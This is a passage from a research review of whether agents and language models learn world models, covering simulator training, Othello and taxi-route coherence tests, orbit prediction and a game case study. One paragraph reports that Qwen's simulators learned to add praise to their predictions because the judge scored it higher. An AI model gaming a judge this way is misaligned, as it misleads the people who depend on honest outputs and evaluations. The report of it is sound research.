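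The last row of the table shows that predicting everything can do harm. Observations contain unpredictable details, such as product names and identifiers, and the ordinary loss pushes hardest on the tokens to which the model gives the lowest probability. PaW's loss pushes about 100 times less on a token to which the model gave a 1% probability, and it ignores any token to which the model gave more than 20%.

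That threshold matters for the theorems because it lets a model learn what can happen without learning precisely how often. If a latch opens on 70% of pushes, a model that put the chance anywhere between 20% and 80% would incur no penalty, whichever result followed. Learning what can happen was enough to improve results on the two benchmarks, but the either-or bets would require accurate probabilities.

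Other projects also had to decide what an agent should predict. *ECHO* (2026) applied the ordinary loss to the output of a computer terminal, and reports that this beat reinforcement learning alone and roughly doubled single-attempt success on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. *Model What Matters* (2026) found ECHO's approach unstable and sometimes worse than reinforcement learning alone. Its own method trains the model only on the parts of an observation that bear on later decisions. *Beyond Next-Observation Prediction* (2026) has an agent first state what it understands about its situation and what it is unsure of, then builds the training targets from those statements. This consistently beat predicting the next observation, though the paper tested only Qwen models.

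*Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) uses a separate predictor for the result of each action the agent might take. A critic, a network that estimates future success, scores each predicted result, and the agent learns to prefer actions with higher scores. Predictions therefore matter in training for their effect on the task. The more selective methods may leave an agent with a world model that is accurate only where its tasks require it.

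### Language models trained as simulators

A developer can also train a language model to simulate the environment. *Qwen-AgentWorld* describes two such models, trained on more than 10 million records of agents using terminals, websites, phones and other software. The models first learned to predict the environment's responses in the records, and then to reason step by step before predicting. Finally, reinforcement learning rewarded predictions that another language model judged close to the real response. A small share of the reward came from automatic checks.

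The Qwen team scored the models before and after this training on a 100-point scale for how well their predictions matched the real responses. The smaller model's score rose from 47.7 to 56.4 and the larger model's from 54.7 to 58.7. In a separate experiment, the team applied the reinforcement stage to terminal records alone, and scores also rose by 5 to 12 points on web search, programming tools and other tool calls. The models therefore seem to have learned something more general than the format of a terminal's output.

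Such a simulator can train other agents. The team had an agent practise in 4,000 simulated office and computing environments, and its score on one set of real tasks rose from 47.9 to 55.0. When a general-purpose model without simulator training simulated the environments instead, the agent scored 47.8, which suggests that the quality of the simulation matters.

Accuracy about the real world matters less than that result implies. For web search, the simulator invented fictional worlds, such as a 2029 phone market with nonexistent models. An agent trained there scored 50.3% on a test of real searching, against 45.6% for one trained with a live search engine. The simulator left full answers out of its search results by design, so its agent learned to open the pages. The live engine's results often contained enough information, so the other agent learned to open fewer. Agents can evidently learn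 useful habits from a fictional environment, so a simulator's success in training them is weak evidence that it models the real world.

The team also tried the simulator training on an agent. After practising only single-response prediction, without tools, the model improved on seven agent benchmarks, including a rise from 33.3% to 39.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.0. In one task, a mail server was rejecting messages. Before the training, the model predicted that changing the server's routing would be enough, and it ran out of time. Afterwards, it predicted that the server would reject the address before checking the routing, and it fixed the right setting.

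### Whether reinforcement learning improves prediction

The Qwen team also checked the predictions the model wrote in its reasoning on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The share that matched what happened next rose from 69.9% to 78.3% between the two versions of the model. These figures cover only steps where the model made an explicit prediction, so the two versions may have been scored on different steps. The model was also rewarded for good predictions, so the improvement is weak evidence about agents rewarded for finishing tasks.

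Even a reward for prediction can have side effects. The simulators learned to insert praise into their predictions, such as a note that an operation had succeeded with every field correct, because the judge scored such text higher. The team countered this partly with the automatic checks, which praise could not influence.

In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of learning true consequences from the effect of training itself. They trained copies of a 7-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model to predict the next observation. One copy earned rewards for matching the true observation, another for matching a real observation from a different step, and a third by coin flip. They tested the copies in ALFWorld with a list of possible actions provided.

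| Reward | Correct predictions | Success in one attempt | Tasks solved within 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 45.8% | 11.5% | 56.2% |
| Matching the true observation | 57.0% | 37.3% | 83.9% |
| Matching a mismatched observation | 27.3% | 34.6% | 83.2% |
| Coin flip | 52.8% | 30.4% | 87.2% |

The copy trained on mismatched observations became much worse at predicting but three times as successful. Random rewards contain no information about the environment, so the copy rewarded by coin flips probably improved by using abilities the starting model already had. Che and colleagues found that the trained copies compared more actions before choosing and spent 2% to 3% of their steps in repeated cycles, down from 25% for the starting model.

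True observations still helped a little. The copy trained on them succeeded most often on a single attempt, although it did worst of the three when the researchers withheld the list of actions. Lu and colleagues found a clearer benefit, but they compared PaW with agents that reinforcement learning had already improved, so their baseline included any gains from training itself. The Qwen team's comparison for agents had no control with false observations, so some of the gains the team reported may not have come from better prediction.

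These results do not contradict the theorems. An agent can solve ALFWorld tasks by trying things, so success there does not require accurate probabilities. The agent's written predictions can also differ from those implied by its choices. One agent trained on mismatched observations, while holding an apple in front of an open microwave, reasoned that heating the apple would not work because there was no apple inside. It tried anyway and succeeded.

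The coin-flip copies are the most informative about whether reinforcement learning preserves the ability to predict, because their rewards favoured neither good predictions nor bad ones. Their accuracy rose by 7 points in ALFWorld and fell by about 3 in ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks. So this kind of training does not seem to destroy the ability, at least in a small model whose training also penalised it for drifting far from its starting point. But neither Che and colleagues' experiment nor the Qwen team's accuracy check covers the usual case, in which the only reward is for completing the task.

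Researchers could test that case by training two copies of one base model on simulated doors, rewarding one only for success and training the other to predict observations as well. They would then compare the probability each copy states that a push will work with the probability implied by its either-or bets. If the success-only copy's bets stayed accurate while its stated probabilities became inaccurate, asking an agent what will happen would underestimate what its policy encodes. If both became inaccurate while the copy still completed ordinary tasks, success on those tasks would be poor evidence of a world model.

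## What direct tests of language models' world models have found

Researchers have also tested for world models directly, instead of using the theorems to infer them from an agent's success. Some probe a network's activations for a representation of the current state. Others have a network predict what an action will change, and compare the prediction with what happens. Others check whether a network's answers to different questions could all be true of one world. A network can do well on one of these tests and badly on another, so both sides of the dispute can cite experiments.

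### Boards, places and prepositions

The Othello network that Dubois cites, Othello-GPT, comes from *Emergent World Representations* (2023). Kenneth Li and colleagues trained it only to predict the next move. It never saw the 64-square board, yet probes could read the board from its activations. When the researchers altered the activations so that the probes read a different position, the network's predicted moves changed to match, which showed that it was using the representation. Zhu still cites the experiment in 2026 as evidence that world representations emerge in language models.

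Later tests suggest that such networks use the board more narrowly. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained networks on 20 million Othello games, then briefly trained them on small new tasks. Each task assigned every board a random label, 0 or 1, and gave the network 100 examples. Different orders of moves can lead to the same board, so a network that generalised by board would give the same label to every sequence of moves that produced it. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) scored 0.70 for treating equal boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. The same kind of network without Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84.

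Vafa and colleagues think the trained networks group together boards with the same legal moves, because predicting the next move requires no finer distinction. When they trained networks to write out the whole board, the board was often wrong but had exactly the right legal moves. Othello training still helped with some new tasks. The transformer pretrained on Othello identified the player with more tiles 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one trained from scratch.

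*Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, 2023) reports that linear probes could recover the locations of real places, and when events happened, from language models' activations. Kenneth Li and colleagues caution that simple counts of which words occur together already contain a rough linear map of the world, so the network may not have had to infer the geography. This is a good reason to doubt that the network did anything sophisticated, but it is a weaker objection in the dispute over what can be learned from text, because it means that ordinary writing carries this information in an accessible form.

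Tehenan and colleagues looked for finer structure in how a model represents spatial relations, using sentences that placed 61 objects in six relations, such as "above" and "left". Their probes identified the relations almost perfectly, but that is weak evidence on its own, because the word "above" is in the sentence and the probe only has to detect it. How the relations combine is more interesting. If the network represents space geometrically, its average activations for "above" and "right" should add up to a vector that points the same way as its average for "diagonally above and right". The researchers measured this by the cosine of the angle between the two directions, which is 1 if they match and 0 if they are at right angles. The cosine averaged 0.99 after they reduced the activations to a few dimensions that captured the main differences, but only 0.40 in the full activations.

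These experiments all concern the current state of a situation, and none tests whether a language model can predict what happens to the cup if someone removes the table.

### A street map from taxi directions

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested for coherence using taxi trips in Manhattan. They computed routes between the start and end points of real trips on a map of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They wrote each route as an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions, and trained transformers to predict the next direction. One transformer learned from shortest routes, one from routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths, and one from random walks through the city.

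All three models gave valid directions for 96% to 99% of new trips, and the first found the shortest route 97% of the time. Their preferred next turn was almost always legal. Vafa and colleagues argue that checking whether the next move is legal is a weak test. Their example is a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a program that has no information about the board and picks columns at random will make a legal move on more than 99% of boards.

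Vafa and colleagues built stronger tests from the Myhill–Nerode theorem about formal languages, which implies that two states differ only if some sequence of moves is legal from one and not from the other. The compression test takes two routes that reach the same intersection on the way to the same destination, and checks whether the network accepts the same continuations after both. The distinction test takes routes that lead to different states, and checks whether the network accepts the continuations that are legal from only one of them. The researchers also introduced detours by sometimes replacing the network's chosen turn with another legal one.

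| Training routes | Probe finds current intersection | Compression precision | Distinction recall | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, detours on 1% of turns | Valid routes, detours on 10% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91% | 10% | 20% | 99% | 69% | 8% |
| Shortest, altered lengths | 92% | 5% | 24% | 96% | 52% | 3% |
| Random walks | 99% | 50% | 100% | 99% | 99% | 100% |

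Sequences in the shortest-route training data averaged about 40 tokens. At a 1% detour rate, roughly a third of trips that long would include a detour, and the share of valid routes fell by 30 percentage points. So one detour usually made the network fail, even though a probe could nearly always identify the intersection the route had reached.

The researchers then tried to draw the map implied by each network's directions, using 6,400 generated trips. Their algorithm added a false street only when a route could not be drawn with real ones. The map from the random-walk network had streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. Occasional errors do not explain this, because when the researchers put errors into correct routes at the same rate as the network made them, the algorithm drew a map much closer to the real one.

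The theorems do not rule out such a result, because an agent with narrow competence can have an incoherent model. The goal "reach this destination" has a depth of only 1, which is too shallow for a useful error bound. A forced detour is close to a deeper goal, such as "turn east here, then reach the destination", and the networks trained on shortest routes did badly on detours.

The random-walk network is a harder case, because it coped with detours but failed half the compression tests. But the theorems do not require an agent to treat two histories alike when they lead to the same place. An agent could choose well after both routes and still accept different unlikely turns after each. Nobody has measured this network's regret on the goals used in the proofs.

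Training data made a similar difference in Othello. Vafa and colleagues tested two existing networks, one trained on championship games and the other on synthetic games. Both did well on the older tests. When the researchers replaced some moves with other legal ones, the synthetic-game network kept playing almost perfectly, while the championship network failed at once. Games between good players, like shortest routes, leave most possible positions unvisited.

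The same study tested eight language models on puzzles about seating three people in three seats. The statements "A is in seat 1 and B is in seat 2" and "B is in seat 2 and C is in seat 3" leave the same single arrangement, so a model should accept the same further statements after either. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored only 21% on the compression test, which checks for this. The highest score was 53%, from a version of Qwen 1.5. The result is evidence that a model can solve puzzles accurately without treating equivalent descriptions alike, but it is weaker evidence about current systems because these models are more than two years old.

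Changing the training objective has so far helped only a little. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on the shortest taxi routes to predict up to eight directions ahead. They also pushed the network's forecasts towards its own later activations, an idea they relate to LeCun's JEPA. Compression precision rose from 10.8% to 14.3%, and valid routes with 1% detours rose from 69.2% to 73.3%. This was a partial step towards predicting in an abstract space, which LeCun argues produces better world models, and it did not produce a coherent map of Manhattan.

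### Planets without gravity

In their 2025 study, Vafa and colleagues also tested whether a network that predicts orbits has learned mechanics. Johannes Kepler could predict the planets' positions from the shapes of their orbits without a theory of force. Isaac Newton's laws explain the same orbits and apply to many other problems. The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a 109-million-parameter transformer to predict each planet's next position. On solar systems it had not seen, its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² (the share of variation explained) above 0.9999.

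They then trained the network on a small number of true gravitational forces and had it predict the rest. Newton's law gives the force between a sun of mass m₁ and a planet of mass m₂ at distance r as

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where G is a constant. The network's predictions were poor. A program that searches for formulas found a different law for each of five samples of solar systems, including one in which the force depended only on the cosine of a cosine of the sun's mass. The same program recovered Newton's law all five times from the predictions of a simple comparison method that had the true masses, positions and velocities.

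The test could be considered unfair because a planet's mass has almost no effect on its own orbit, so a network that sees only positions can't infer it. The researchers partly addressed this by supplying two true force values for each test trajectory. Those values fix the effect of the masses, so the network only had to work out how force changes with distance. The researchers also tried pairs of bodies with similar masses, and the implied law was still wrong.

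A follow-up suggests that the result depends on how much of the orbit the network sees. According to *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), transformers that see only the last two positions compute gravitational forces internally, while those that see a long history learn Kepler's kind of model. Over a short interval Δt, the next position is approximately

xₜ₊₁ ≈ 2xₜ − xₜ₋₁ + a(Δt)²,

where a is the acceleration due to gravity. A network that has only xₜ and xₜ₋₁ needs a to make an accurate prediction, but a network that has hundreds of earlier positions can fit a curve to them. So transformers can learn Newton's model, but predicting orbits does not force them to. No agent acts in this environment, and the necessity theorems therefore do not cover it. Still, the lesson is similar to that of Wentworth's version of the good regulator theorem, where a system has to store only what its range of tasks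 requires.

Vafa and colleagues ran a small test on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions of a planet and the true force at ten of them, described only as "outcomes", and had to predict the force at the rest. Across five solar systems, most of the predictions were poor. Newton's law was certainly in the models' training data, so they failed either to recognise that it applied or to carry out hundreds of calculations, and the experiment doesn't show which.

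### Predicting what an action will do

*From Word to World* (2025), by Yixia Li and colleagues, is the most direct test of world models in the theorems' sense. A language model gets the record of a task so far in a text environment and an agent's next action, and has to predict the environment's reply. The researchers compared models trained mainly on records of GPT-4o doing such tasks with models given only instructions or a few examples. The table gives the share of replies each model predicted exactly. TextWorld is a text game, and StableToolBench is a set of calls to software tools.

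| Environment | Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | Trained 7-billion-parameter model | Trained model's consistency over whole tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 64.7% | 77.0% | 99.9% | 96% |
| SciWorld | 56.8% | 73.1% | 98.6% | 91% |
| TextWorld | 17.7% | 49.1% | 70.6% | 92% |
| WebShop | 58.8% | 56.7% | 79.1% | 67% |
| StableToolBench | 0% | 0% | 48.9% | not tested |

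To test consistency, the researchers had an agent complete a task inside the trained simulator, then repeated its actions in the real environment. They divided the success rate of the repeated actions by the agent's success rate when it worked in the real environment from the start. The table shows this ratio averaged over seven agents. In TextWorld, consistency was 92%, even though the simulator's exact accuracy of 70.6% would leave almost no ten-step runs free of errors. Most of its mismatches must have been harmless or only differences in wording.

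The consistency ratio can make the simulator look better than it is when the agent is weak. GPT-4o-mini got a perfect ratio in ALFWorld, but it completed only 7.7% of the tasks, both inside and outside the simulator.

The simulator drifted most in WebShop, where it had to invent search results. When the researchers started it with real search results, consistency with GPT-4o as the agent rose from 56% to nearly 100%. The simulators were also less reliable with agents that behaved differently from the one in the training records. In SciWorld, a simulator trained on 4,000 records of GPT-4o had a consistency of 49% with the weaker GPT-4o-mini. Training on 4,000 records from four different agents instead raised it to 81%. As with taxis and Othello, a network trained on one capable agent's choices was worse at predicting what happens after other choices.

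These results refute the strongest form of the claim that next-token predictors cannot predict the consequences of actions. The trained models learned by ordinary text prediction, and in ALFWorld they remained reliable in rooms and layouts not included in their training. Some predictions of this kind require inference as well as recall. In an example from *Qwen-AgentWorld*, a simulator has to work out how much memory a Python script's arrays will need to predict the resulting error message.

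But the researchers trained these simulators for the purpose, and models without that training did less well. Exact matching probably understates what those models knew. Three examples raised GPT-5's score in ALFWorld from 35.1% to 67.1%, which is easier to explain if the examples mainly taught it the expected format. Even so, critics can fairly say that general-purpose models predicted shopping pages and tool outputs badly.

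### A game with written rules

*Why We Need World Models for AGI* (Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with an agent trained in an explicit simulator, using an invented game called FLUX. The game starts with the numbers 2, 1, 3, 1, 2 in a row. Two players, the Shrinker and the Amplifier, take turns to double a number or halve it, rounding down, and a number that reaches zero disappears. The Shrinker wins if only one number is left, and the Amplifier wins if the total exceeds 20. If neither has happened after 15 moves, the Shrinker wins if fewer than three numbers remain, and otherwise the Amplifier wins.

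A language model turned the written rules into a Python simulator, and a reinforcement-learning agent practised in it for 30,000 games. The agent then played 200 games against each of GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had the rules and saw the current row at every turn. The agent won 79% of the 600 games and the language models won 11%. The researchers attributed the remaining 10% to invalid moves. The language models overlooked the total of 20 and tried to change numbers that had already disappeared.

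Alaswad and colleagues caution that this is an illustrative case study in one simplified game, not evidence that agents with explicit models generally do better or that sequence models have an inherent limit. Their results suggest two more reasons for caution. The agent had 30,000 games of practice and the language models had none, so the comparison does not separate the effect of having a simulator from the effect of practice. The trained agent, playing the Shrinker, also lost all 1,000 games against a simple program that used hand-written rules to look one move ahead. The same trained Shrinker beat the language models in 76% to 79% of games, so the language models did far worse against it than a program with no simulator.

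The trained agent is also an odd example to use for world models. It stored Q-values for about 3,000 positions in each role and could choose its moves from those tables, so it is more like the robot with the printed card of bets than a planner that imagines results. The simulator predicted what moves do, and a language model wrote it. The experiment therefore shows that one language model could turn written rules into an exact predictor, while three others with the same rules played badly. Those three dated from 2024 or early 2025.

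### Extraction from a real language model

A search in October 2026 found no study that runs the theorems' extraction procedure on a real language model, though it may have missed some. The reconstruction of Manhattan's map comes closest, because it uses only a network's output. But the researchers could not have asked the taxi network to choose between two plans, because its input holds only an origin and a destination. Their algorithm also had to assume that the directions described a single map, and it produced false streets when they did not.

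Each agent that Richens and colleagues tested planned with one explicit model, so its mistakes on different goals came from the same wrong numbers. The orbit network, by contrast, behaved as if it had a different law for each sample. If a language model is like the orbit network, the odds an experimenter extracts for one command might depend on the bets used to extract them.

If an agent meets the theorem's regret bound, every probability estimate lies within the stated error of the true value, so two estimates of the same probability can differ by at most twice that error. With goals of depth 51 and a failure rate of 0.1, the error is at most 0.11. An experimenter could therefore test a model without knowing the true probabilities, by extracting the probability of one command's outcome twice, with a different alternative action each time. If the two estimates differed by more than 0.22,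 the model could not have met the bound on both sets of goals. Close agreement would not prove that the model was competent, because it could be wrong in the same way both times.
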